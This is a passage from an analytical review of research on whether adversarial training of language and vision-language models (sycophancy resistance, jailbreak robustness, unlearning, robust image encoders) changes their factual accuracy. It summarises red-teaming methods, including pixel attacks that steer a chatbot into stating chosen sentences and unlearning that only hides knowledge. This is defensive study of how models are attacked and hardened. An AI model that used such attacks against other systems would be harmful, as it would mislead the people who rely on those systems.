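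Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else such training changes. In one test, the model answers correctly, then a user suggests a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" In the other, the model answers wrongly, then receives a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the evidence, averaged over four question sets.

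They then used DPO to train the model either only to keep correct answers under pressure or also to accept true evidence ("joint" training). The table gives changes in percentage points. PopQA contains questions about people and things of varying fame, EX-FEVER contains claims to verify, and AQuA contains mathematical word problems.

| Questions | Training | Gives in to pressure | Accepts true evidence | Accuracy with no feedback |
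|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | +5.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| PopQA | Pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +7.8 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +5.6 |
| EX-FEVER | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −7.1 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +2.6 |
| AQuA | Pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −5.7 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | +0.4 |

On EX-FEVER, training against pressure made the model stubborn, but the training would have looked successful if measured only by how often the model gave in.

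The other models show the same pattern. Across four models and four sets of questions, training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases. In 9 of those 12, the model also became worse at accepting true evidence, either from a reference note or stated as the user's own view. Accuracy on plain questions rose in eight cases and fell in eight, for an average change of −0.2 points. This fits the view well, because the training rewarded the model for keeping answers that were already right and so offered little reward for getting more questions right.

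Joint training usually helps but isn't reliable. It reduced yielding while improving at least one measure of accepting evidence in 10 of the 16 cases, but in only one of four for Qwen3-8B, which was initially the hardest to pressure. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two behaviours share mechanisms inside the model. Of the 50 neurons that mattered most for each behaviour on TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 were the same. The evidence notes in the study were always true, so it's unknown whether joint training also makes a model easier to mislead with false ones.

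Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, use the reward to try to separate the behaviours. Each training question comes with one of two passages that support opposite answers, while a user claiming authority pushes one of those answers. The model earns a reward for staying close to its answer to the same passage without the pressure, and for following the passage when it contradicts the user. The results suggest that it learned to do both. Sycophancy fell by 16 to 17 points in all five models tested on a separate test in which the prompt suggests a wrong answer, although the training contained no prompts of that form.

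But this reward trains the model to be faithful to a passage more than to be truthful. Even its "factual correctness" term compares the response with the answer the model gives to the passage when it isn't pressured. Two opposing passages on a physics question can't both be right, so some of the training probably rewards false answers. The measurements should also be read with some caution, since one table gives −0.78 for a quantity defined as an average probability, which can't be negative. The main results don't include accuracy on plain questions.

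*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) applies similar training to models that answer questions about audio. A quarter of its 5,000 training examples contain accurate feedback instead of misleading feedback. Including them is a sensible precaution, but the paper still defines success as the model being misled less often.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, shows how much a stubborn model can lose. Lee told Qwen3-4B "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong, and gave no reasons. With room to reason in its reply, the model abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but fixed 43.2% of its wrong ones. It had started with 66% accuracy, so the net effect was:

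0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ +5.7 percentage points

At those rates, a vague objection raises the accuracy of any model that starts below 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or about 76%. Training a model never to change its answer without new evidence would lose this gain. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, the model fixed only 12.3% of its wrong answers and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, so the same training would look harmless in a test with short replies.

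Lee added a fixed pattern to Qwen3-4B's activations but didn't train the models to resist pressure. In a test without reasoning, the strongest setting cut the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### False and missing premises

Questions with false premises call for a correction, so training on them also targets false answers directly. Sathyanathan and colleagues, citing three studies from 2023, write that even models trained for this task struggle to identify and refute false presuppositions.

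One problem is that correcting a false premise requires knowing that it is false. A model that doesn't know whether a premise is true can still be rewarded for doubting it if most premises in the training or test are false. Wang and colleagues tested models on 300 false and 300 true presuppositions built from a database of facts. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each rejected 277 of the false ones, so a test of false premises alone would have rated them equally. But Gemini accepted 222 of the true ones, and Qwen only 78.

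These were fact-checking prompts, but a model could learn the same shortcut in training. The usual precaution is to mix in questions with true premises. The only fine-tuning method in Wang and colleagues' comparison does this and adds ordinary questions to preserve general ability, but they had the resources to test it on only one small model.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) covers the related case of a *missing* premise, such as a mathematics problem that omits a number needed to solve it. Its reinforcement learning uses incomplete problems alongside the original answerable ones, and its evaluation includes ordinary mathematics tests. The answerable problems and the ordinary tests are both needed to catch a model that has learned to treat every question as incomplete.

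### Do the questions need to be adversarial?

The studies above mostly change the inputs and the training target together. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) varied only the inputs, in a large randomised experiment. Crowdworkers wrote five questions about each of a set of Wikipedia passages and marked the answers in the text. Some earned a bonus for each question that fooled a language model, either BERT or ELECTRA, while others wrote questions with no model to fool. The training target was always the correct answer.

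They then trained models on equal numbers of each kind of question, matched by passage. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores, averaged across three older adversarial test sets and across 12 other test sets. None of the workers had tried to fool RoBERTa.

| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| 11,300 that fooled BERT | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| 11,300 written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 33.5% | 42.6% |
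| 11,300 written normally | 24.3% | 43.9% |
| 23,100 existing questions | 26.7% | 46.6% |
| Existing questions and those that fooled BERT | 36.9% | 42.2% |
| Existing questions and those written to fool BERT | 37.0% | 47.0% |
| Existing questions and those written normally | 28.7% | 47.7% |

Training on adversarial questions clearly improved scores on adversarial tests. On the other tests, it led to lower scores than training on the same number of normal questions, and adding only the successful attacks to the existing data lowered the average by more than four points. DROP was the only test where training on the successful attacks led to higher scores than training on normal questions, and its creators had also built it by trying to fool a model.

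The selection of questions probably explains much of this. Workers who earn a bonus for fooling BERT stop asking the kinds of questions it answers well. In the development set, only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the normal ones. A model trained on the questions that remain learns from an unrepresentative sample of what people ask.

This is a problem for a simple version of the view, because ordinary performance suffered even though the training had the right target. Mixing in the existing questions narrowed the gap between successful attacks and normal questions only from 5.9 points to 5.5. The results are weaker evidence about today's chatbots, because they come from small models that copied answers from a passage.

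The experiment also raises the question of whether developers need adversarial inputs at all, if most of the improvement comes from the training target. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward factual answers directly, without first searching for inputs that provoke false ones. Its binary reward reduced hallucinations more consistently than the other reinforcement-learning rewards tested, partly because the models learned to abstain when unsure. To protect other skills, training stopped if a score on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. A fair comparison would be to train two copies of a current model on the same true answers, one with adversarial inputs and one with ordinary inputs, and then test both on unmanipulated questions.

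## Evidence on ordinary factual questions in language models

The most direct way to test whether adversarial training makes a language model more truthful is to train it against attacks and then ask it ordinary factual questions. The main papers on adversarial training for chatbots come close to this by measuring academic knowledge and the general quality of replies before and after training, and most of these scores fall. The papers don't include TruthfulQA, SimpleQA or other hallucination tests.

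### Knowledge tests after training against jailbreaks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT and CAPO, their two methods of training on perturbed embeddings, using unmanipulated multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC. ARC consists of school science questions, divided into an easy and a hard set.

| Model and method | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 69.4% → 67.3% | 71.1% → 68.2% | 50.5% → 46.5% |
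| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 69.4% → 67.2% | 71.1% → 71.6% | 50.5% → 45.2% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 38.9% → 38.3% | 71.4% → 60.5% | 41.5% → 39.8% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 38.9% → 37.5% | 71.4% → 68.8% | 41.5% → 37.1% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 54.3% → 50.7% | 79.1% → 77.5% | 50.8% → 51.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 60.3% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 74.2% | 52.5% → 48.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 43.2% → 43.0% | 66.0% → 65.6% | 41.8% → 40.0% |

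(The paper's results table labels the Zephyr model CAPO, but its list of training settings has Zephyr under CAT.)

Nineteen of the 21 comparisons show a loss. MMLU scores fell in all seven trained models, by 2.0 points on average. The test used 5,700 questions, so chance could easily explain the smallest changes but probably not the drops of 3.6 points.

Correct guesses make the loss look smaller than it is. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. On that simple assumption, Mistral's drop from 54.3% to 50.7% means that the share it could answer without guessing fell from 39.1% to 34.3%, or by 4.8 points.

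Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of hallucination, because the right answer is always among the options and the model never has to decide whether it knows enough to answer. Two models with the same MMLU score could differ a lot in how often they invent a date when asked for one. The drops in score suggest that the models knew slightly less after training, or used what they knew slightly less well, but they don't show how the rate of false statements changed.

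Xhonneux and colleagues also trained seven versions of Gemma with different settings. These ranged from highly robust but useless to less robust but slightly more useful than the original model. At the robust extreme, the MMLU score was about zero. Random guessing would get 25%, so that version had presumably stopped giving usable answers, which is different from forgetting the facts.

The table leaves out another drawback, refusals, because the tests didn't use the chat template. With the template, the undefended models refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions, while Zephyr refused 217 after CAT and the R2D2 model refused 308. If those 308 questions were no harder than the rest, refusing them would lower R2D2's accuracy by about 3 points without adding false statements.

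### How much of the change comes from the attacks

Fine-tuning alone can lower a model's accuracy, so to isolate the effect of the attacks, researchers need a second copy that gets the same training without them. Xhonneux and colleagues ran this comparison for CAPO on two models, mainly to check where the robustness came from. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points.

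| Test | Gemma-2B, no attacks | Gemma-2B, attacks | Phi-3-Mini, no attacks | Phi-3-Mini, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.1 | −1.4 | −4.1 | −2.2 |
| ARC, easy | +9.4 | −2.6 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| ARC, hard | +10.7 | −4.4 | −5.9 | −5.3 |

Including attacks in the training lowered Gemma's scores on all three tests, by 1.3, 12.0 and 15.1 points, but raised Phi-3-Mini's, by 1.9, 2.6 and 0.6 points, compared with fine-tuning without them. Phi-3-Mini still scored below the original model on two of the tests. The rest of the fine-tuning seems to have caused those losses, though a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute them to the attacks. With only two small models and one reported result for each, it's hard to conclude more than that including attacks can either raise or lower scores.

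Sheshadri and colleagues made a similar comparison for latent adversarial training. Llama-3-8B scored 63.8% on MMLU originally and 63.9% after plain refusal training. When they added attacks on the embeddings and internal activations to this training, it scored 61.3%, averaged over three training runs with a standard error of 0.9 points. Here the attacks do seem to have lowered the score by about 2.6 points. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, so widespread refusal is unlikely to explain the drop.

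Training against prompt injection has had smaller side effects. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

### Losses that knowledge tests can miss

A model can keep most of its MMLU score and still give much worse replies. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* measures how often a judge model prefers a chatbot's replies to an older OpenAI model's, adjusted for length. The table compares this win rate with the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient, the token-swapping attack.

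| Model | Win rate before and after CAT | Attack success before and after CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% → 36.7% | 84.6% → 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% → 15.8% | 74.6% → 7.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% → 67.5% | 41.0% → 23.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% → 45.7% | 11.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% → 77.1% | 71.2% → 20.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% → 41.8% | 41.8% → 18.0% |

The win rate fell by 35 points on average. Mistral's fell by 75 points, while its MMLU score fell by 3.6 points in the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues. Those tests used an older version of Mistral and different training settings, so the contrast is only suggestive.

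These losses don't measure factuality either, because a judge may mark a reply down for being false, a refusal, or too vague to be useful. Their size also depends heavily on the details of training. A variant of CAT that adds a penalty on the embedding matrix raised Vicuna's win rate from 36.7% to 65.1% but lowered Llama-3.1's from 45.7% to 29.7%.

### Adversarial training that makes a model forget

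Adversarial training can greatly change factual answers when it targets factual knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent perturbations for "unlearning", which trains a model to stop answering questions about a dangerous topic. The perturbations push the model to recall the topic, and the training rewards it for still failing to recall it.

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on potentially dangerous biology. One unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and the same method with latent perturbations during training reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The questions were not perturbed, so the training also affected ordinary inputs, lowering accuracy as intended.

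Unlearning had mostly stopped the models from using the knowledge, much of which remained. When Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models on a single batch of two examples for up to 20 rounds, accuracy returned to 63.0% for the model unlearned without perturbations and to 55.4% for the one unlearned with them. A test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish this suppression from a real loss of knowledge.

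### FreeLB's gains on clean text

Earlier work on language understanding is more encouraging and shows that adversarial training can improve accuracy on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues tested one such method, FreeLB, on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger model.

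But GLUE mostly tests whether a model understands the sentences it is given. A model could improve on it without learning or recalling any more facts about the world.

Abouzaid and colleagues tested FreeLB with Llama-3-8B on tasks closer to factual accuracy. FEVER tests whether a model can judge if claims are true, and HotpotQA tests whether it can combine several facts to answer a question. The other two tests cover common sense and social situations. The attacks misspell words or replace them with near-synonyms.

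| Accuracy | Undefended, clean | FreeLB, clean | Undefended, attacked | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8% | 76.3% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | 44.0% | 46.8% | 51.0% | 43.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.1% | 74.1% | 48.0% | 22.1% |
| Social IQA | 52.6% | 82.1% | 40.6% | 65.0% |

Taken at face value, the FEVER row is the best evidence here that adversarial training reduces factual errors on ordinary inputs. The model trained with FreeLB answers every claim, so its 24.6-point gain can't come from refusing difficult ones.

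There are good reasons to doubt that adversarial training caused all of this gain, though. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they fine-tuned all models on each task's training data, but it's unclear whether this includes the undefended one. If it doesn't, the gain includes the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER. The results of another defence in the same study make this more plausible. That defence removes the dominant direction from the model's internal representation of each input and uses no adversarial training, and it scored 81.7% on FEVER and 79.3% on HotpotQA. Removing one direction would probably not be enough to raise HotpotQA accuracy by 35 points.

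Greater robustness also doesn't explain the gains on clean questions in CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA. On CommonsenseQA, FreeLB scored 6 points higher than the undefended model on clean questions but 26 points lower under attack. HotpotQA shows the same pattern with smaller differences.

Some of the figures also look wrong. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than when it was not attacked. When a model answers every question, its accuracy under attack and the attack success rate should add up to 100%, because each answer is either right or wrong. In five of the eight cases, the published figures add up to more than 103%, and in one case to 111%.

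The gain on HotpotQA is small. FreeLB reached 47.3 on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Abouzaid and colleagues cite LLM-Wiki, a 2026 system without adversarial training that scored 83.9.

They also tested FreeLB on two subjects absent from its training data. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 62.5% on aerospace engineering and from 45.0% to 48.0% on climate science. The engineering test had only 80 questions, so much of its gain could be due to chance. The climate test had 2,364 questions, so its 3-point gain is more reliable, but the doubt about the baseline applies here too.

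### Counting the questions a system refuses

The study's headline result, a gain of up to 43.34 points in clean accuracy, comes from a hybrid system that chooses among three components for each question. One component rejects a question if the model's first token is too uncertain, another uses a model trained to label its answers as sure or unsure, and the third is the method that removes a dominant direction. The study uses FreeLB only as a baseline.

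The hybrid can also refuse to answer, and its accuracy covers only the questions it answers. On FEVER it refused 14.1% of the claims and was right on 95.1% of those it answered. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, so that refusals don't count as successes.

| Test and system | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, undefended | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0% |
| FEVER, FreeLB | 76.3% | 23.7% | 0% |
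| FEVER, direction removal alone | 81.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| FEVER, hybrid | 81.7% | 4.2% | 14.1% |
| HotpotQA, undefended | 44.0% | 56.0% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, FreeLB | 46.8% | 53.2% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, direction removal alone | 79.3% | 20.7% | 0% |
| HotpotQA, hybrid | 68.5% | 9.3% | 22.2% |

Counted this way, the hybrid's gain on FEVER is 29.9 points rather than 43.3. It got no more claims right than its direction-removal component did alone, but it replaced most of that component's wrong answers with refusals. On HotpotQA it made fewer errors but also got fewer questions right. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that reducing hallucinations also loses some answers. This may be a good trade where wrong answers are worse than refusals, but the results are evidence for selective refusal rather than adversarial training.

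The other two components can't go in the table, because their refusal rates on clean questions are still marked "TBC".

### Where the claim in recent surveys comes from

Some recent surveys recommend adversarial training as a remedy for hallucination. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) list it among the training methods for preventing hallucinations. They write that it reduces hallucinations on adversarial or noisy examples, but this claim does not cover ordinary questions.

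The works cited in support don't establish even the narrower claim. One is an earlier survey. Another, by Ren and colleagues, generates adversarial text to improve text classification, in which the model picks a label rather than writing factual statements. A third, "LLM Lies", tested a filter, not adversarial training.

In their comparison of prevention methods, Lamba and colleagues also report a robust accuracy of 89.3% under PGD. This figure comes from a study of image classifiers that used handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and they note that such robustness may not fully transfer to language.

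Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest collecting "trick questions" that make a model hallucinate and training it on the correct responses. In their example, a user asks for a summary of the 2025 annual report of a fictional bank. Before training, the model invents a summary, but afterwards it replies that it can't find the report because the bank doesn't exist.

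The example is invented, and Pesaranghader and Li cite no studies and report no measurements of this method. The proposal is reasonable, but it depends on choosing a truthful target, as did the experiments with misleading documents. It gives no reason to expect that training a model to refuse harmful requests would have the same effect.

### Why newer models don't settle the question

Newer models are both harder to attack and more accurate, which might suggest that one improvement caused the other. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.8% for GPT-4o in 2024 to between 28% and 47% for the four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in late 2025. These figures are about a year old, and they overstate how often the models are wrong in everyday use because SimpleQA's creators selected hard questions.

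A new generation of models usually differs from the last in size, training data, reasoning and how the developer rewards declining to answer, as well as in any adversarial training. Each of these can change the factual error rate. If a developer introduced a simple self-check, like the one in those late-2025 tests, at the same time as adversarial training, both robustness and factuality would improve, even if the adversarial training had no effect on factuality.

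GPT-5 already had a lower error rate before OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, so those attacks can't have caused it. The mixed results for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 also suggest that robustness and factuality don't always improve together.

Even one round of ordinary fine-tuning can change factuality scores. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming, with no adversarial inputs. They compared 15 kinds of behaviour before and after training, including truthfulness on TruthfulQA and made-up answers on the HalluLens test. Imitation training on worked solutions changed scores across these behaviours by 5.0 points on average, with about as many improving as getting worse. Factuality was among the areas it affected most. Reinforcement learning on the same subjects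 changed scores by 1.5 points on average.

A change of a few points on TruthfulQA after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence about its effect unless another copy of the model gets similar training without the attacks. What the training rewards can affect the score more than the attacks do. In two runs by Chaduvula and colleagues, neither of which used perturbed inputs, standard DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score from 50.0% to 47.2%, while a version of DPO that rewards factual replies raised it.

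The safeguards that developers add to adversarial training complicate the comparison further. Elcock and colleagues tested a KL penalty on two of their models. The strongest penalty cut the average change from 4.7 points to 2.3, reducing improvements as well as damage. If a model's factual error rate stays the same after adversarial training, the penalty may have cancelled out an effect that the attacks would otherwise have had.

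Training unrelated to facts or attacks can also cause large changes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming changed most scores only slightly, but it made Llama-3.1-8B answer more of the HalluLens questions, and its hallucination rate changed sharply. If the same training run had also included jailbreaks, someone comparing the trained model with the original could easily have attributed the change to the jailbreaks.

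## Evidence on false descriptions of images

Vision-language models allow a more direct test, because researchers have trained them against pixel attacks and then counted their faithfulness errors on unaltered pictures. In these errors, the model reports an object that isn't in the picture or denies one that is. In three studies of the same chatbot, every robust version scored below the ordinary one. The gap was 4 to 12 points in 2024 and has been 1 to 3 points for the best models since.

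### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5, the open chatbot in these studies, has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that summarise its contents. A projection layer converts those lists into the format of word embeddings. A language model generates a reply from the converted lists and the user's question.

The usual encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar numbers.

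Small changes to the pixels can change the encoder's output so much that the language model describes a different scene. Gradients pass back through the whole model to the pixels, so an attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), as against a classifier. The attacker searches for changes that make either the correct caption less likely or a chosen sentence more likely.

Developers can adversarially train the encoder alone and use it in an existing chatbot. They can also train the projection layer and the language model on attacked images, with the correct reply as the target.

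To measure ordinary errors, all three studies use POPE, the yes-or-no test of whether an object appears in an unaltered picture. They report its F1 score, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

F1 = 100 × 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

A hit is a correct "yes", and an error is any wrong answer, whether "yes" or "no". About half of the questions name an object that is in the image, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67.

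### Making only the encoder robust

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained only the encoder. Their method, FARE, minimises this loss:

max over z within ε of x of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, φ is the encoder being trained, and z is an altered version of the picture x. For every permitted alteration z, φ learns to produce the same numbers that φ₀ produced for x. Training φ took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, and the rest of the chatbot needed no retraining.

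The permitted versions of a picture include the unaltered one, so FARE, like a KL penalty, preserves the original model's mistakes on ordinary pictures. FARE should therefore at best match the original model on POPE.

TeCoA, an older method, trains the encoder to classify attacked pictures correctly into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table compares both methods with ordinary CLIP. The caption score, CIDEr, measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

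| Encoder in LLaVA | Training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 4/255 | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 84.5 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 80.8 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 72.2 |

Adversarially trained encoders resisted targeted attacks better than the caption scores suggest. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell stocks, using 25 pictures for each sentence. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they succeeded every time against ordinary CLIP and never against the two encoders trained at that budget.

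The paper's claim that FARE lowers LLaVA's hallucination rate holds only relative to TeCoA, since ordinary CLIP did best on every part of POPE. FARE scored 4 to 5 points higher than TeCoA even though both methods used ImageNet pictures and the same budgets, which suggests that the training target matters. FARE's target keeps everything the original encoder represented, while TeCoA's keeps only what helps to tell ImageNet's 1,000 categories apart.

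A newer method further reduces the drop in performance on ordinary pictures. In *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a small vision-language model describes each picture before and after an attack. Preference training then favours the description of the unaltered picture over that of the attacked one, and a second term in the training objective rewards giving the good description even under attack. Training changes only the encoder, which can then be used in a larger chatbot.

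With this encoder, LLaVA scored 115.3 on captions for clean images, almost the same as with ordinary CLIP, and 47.6 under attack at 4/255. But the preferred description used in training comes from the model itself, so training also rewards any objects the model invents in it. Caption scores measure overall similarity to human captions, so they are only a rough guide to invented objects.

### Adversarial training from the start

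FARE and TeCoA make an already trained encoder more robust by training it further on about a million pictures. *Double Visual Defense*, from January 2025, describes an encoder trained on attacked pictures from the beginning. The attack alters a picture so that the encoder matches it to the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match the altered picture to the right one. Training used more than five billion samples and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

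The second defence applies to instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to answer questions about pictures. An attack alters each picture to make the next word of the correct answer less likely, and training teaches the model to produce that word anyway.

| LLaVA version | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked at 8/255 | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 2.6 | 85.9 |
| TeCoA | 94.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
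| FARE | 106.8 | 30.4 | 77.8 |
| New encoder, ordinary tuning | 120.1 | 76.4 | 84.8 |
| New encoder, tuning with attacks at 4/255 | 116.6 | 79.8 | 84.2 |
| New encoder, tuning with attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

The abstract's claim of "fewer hallucinations" is true in comparison with FARE and TeCoA, but the new models did slightly worse than ordinary LLaVA on POPE, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The paper's discussion contains a more careful claim, that hallucination did not increase significantly.

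Even this near-tie is hard to interpret, because the new encoder is larger than CLIP (ViT-H/14 instead of ViT-L/14) and was trained on a different, public collection of pictures with extra computer-written captions. Either difference could raise the POPE score and hide some of the harm from adversarial training. Still, the result shows that a developer with enough data and compute can get a very robust model that makes only slightly more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

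Adding attacks to instruction tuning lowered the POPE score, and larger attacks lowered it more. This comparison keeps the starting encoder the same, so it is better evidence about the effect of adversarial training than the comparison with ordinary CLIP.

### The same encoder, with and without attacks

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, got the opposite result from a similar comparison. They first looked for robust encoders that would work well in a chatbot. For each candidate, they trained a single linear layer to convert its output into CLIP's format, then tested whether the encoder and layer together could still classify attacked pictures by matching them to text. Encoders trained on attacked pictures with captions did much better than those trained only on attacked ImageNet pictures with category labels.

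The main experiments used an encoder of the same size as CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained on images and captions from the web. Two versions of LLaVA were trained with this encoder, one normally and one with attacks during instruction tuning. The attacks used three PGD steps with a budget of 4/255 and ran through the whole model, but training updated only the projection layer and the language model. Updating the encoder as well reduced the caption score under a strong attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

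The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four tests of questions about pictures, with attacks at 8/255.

| LLaVA version | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% | 86.35 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% | 77.06 |
| Robustly pretrained encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% | 83.42 |
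| Same encoder, attacks during tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 84.80 |

AdPO was about as limited as FARE under this strong attack. The robust versions also resisted jailbreaks, although their training included none. Given about 1,200 provocative prompts and an image attacked with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the ordinary model gave 573 toxic replies and the most robust one gave 196.

Adding attacks to instruction tuning raised the POPE score by 1.38 points. The models tuned with and without attacks have the same encoder and tuning stages, so the attacks are a plausible cause of the gain. This is some of the best evidence that adversarial training can reduce errors on unaltered inputs.

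The gain is small, though, and the same step lowered the clean caption score by 4 points and accuracy on clean questions by about 2.5. When the attacks covered both stages of LLaVA's training, POPE rose by only 0.36 points. In *Double Visual Defense*, adding attacks to tuning lowered POPE by 0.6 or 1.8 points. That method also updated the encoder, which might explain the difference, but with so few training runs it could also be chance.

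Malik and colleagues conclude that robust training "improves semantic grounding rather than degrading it", where grounding means basing the reply on what is in the picture. Their scores support this when the comparison is with older robust models or with the same encoder tuned without attacks. But LLaVA with ordinary CLIP scored 1.55 points higher on POPE than their best robust version.

The comparison with CLIP doesn't isolate the performance lost by making the encoder robust either, because the two encoders learned from different images. Measuring that loss would require a third encoder, trained on the same images as the robust one but without attacks.

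### Overlooked and invented objects

The F1 score falls both when a model invents an absent object and when it overlooks a present one, although "hallucination" usually means only the first error. Malik and colleagues also report accuracy for several encoders, and the two scores together are enough to separate the errors.

POPE has three sets of questions, which differ in their absent objects. One uses objects selected at random, another uses common objects, and the "adversarial" set, better described as "tempting", uses objects that often appear with those in the picture.

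On the tempting set, LLaVA with FARE had an accuracy of 78.57% and an F1 of 75.41:

- Errors are 21.43% of all questions.
- For F1 to be 75.41, hits must be 32.86% of all questions.
- Present objects make up 50% of the questions, so the model overlooked 17.14 of those 50, or 34%.
- The remaining errors, 4.29% of all questions, are inventions. Absent objects make up the other 50%, so the model invented 8.6% of them.

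The same calculation for four encoders leads to a different conclusion than F1 alone. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are larger robust encoders. Their developers trained them first on attacked images with captions, then on attacked ImageNet images.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Mean F1 | Present objects overlooked | Common absent objects invented | Tempting absent objects invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 86.35 | 20% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
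| FARE | 77.06 | 34% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| AdvXL-H | 81.98 | 23% | 9.9% | 18.0% |
| AdvXL-G | 82.44 | 22% | 10.7% | 17.8% |

FARE's low score comes almost entirely from missed objects. It reported about as many absent objects as ordinary CLIP did. The AdvXL encoders have higher F1 scores than FARE, and Malik and colleagues describe them as much better at controlling object hallucination, but they reported about twice as many absent objects as FARE did. FARE would therefore be the better choice for a user who wants to avoid made-up objects.

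For the most robust version, the F1 scores alone give a lower bound on how often it invented objects. All three sets include questions about the same present objects, so the model finds the same share of them in each. It scored 87.41 on the random set, which requires finding at least 78% of present objects even if it invented nothing there. Given that share, its score of 81.75 on the tempting set means that it invented at least 12% of the tempting objects, compared with 8.4% for ordinary CLIP. The robust model was therefore clearly worse on the errors that matter most for hallucination.

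Adding attacks to instruction tuning also widened the gap between the random and tempting sets in both studies.

| F1 on POPE | Random objects | Tempting objects | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Visual Defense*, no attacks in tuning | 86.1 | 83.2 | 2.9 |
| *Double Visual Defense*, attacks at 4/255 | 85.9 | 81.7 | 4.2 |
| *Double Visual Defense*, attacks at 8/255 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 5.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, no attacks in tuning | 85.42 | 81.03 | 4.39 |
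| Malik and colleagues, attacks at 4/255 | 87.41 | 81.75 | 5.66 |

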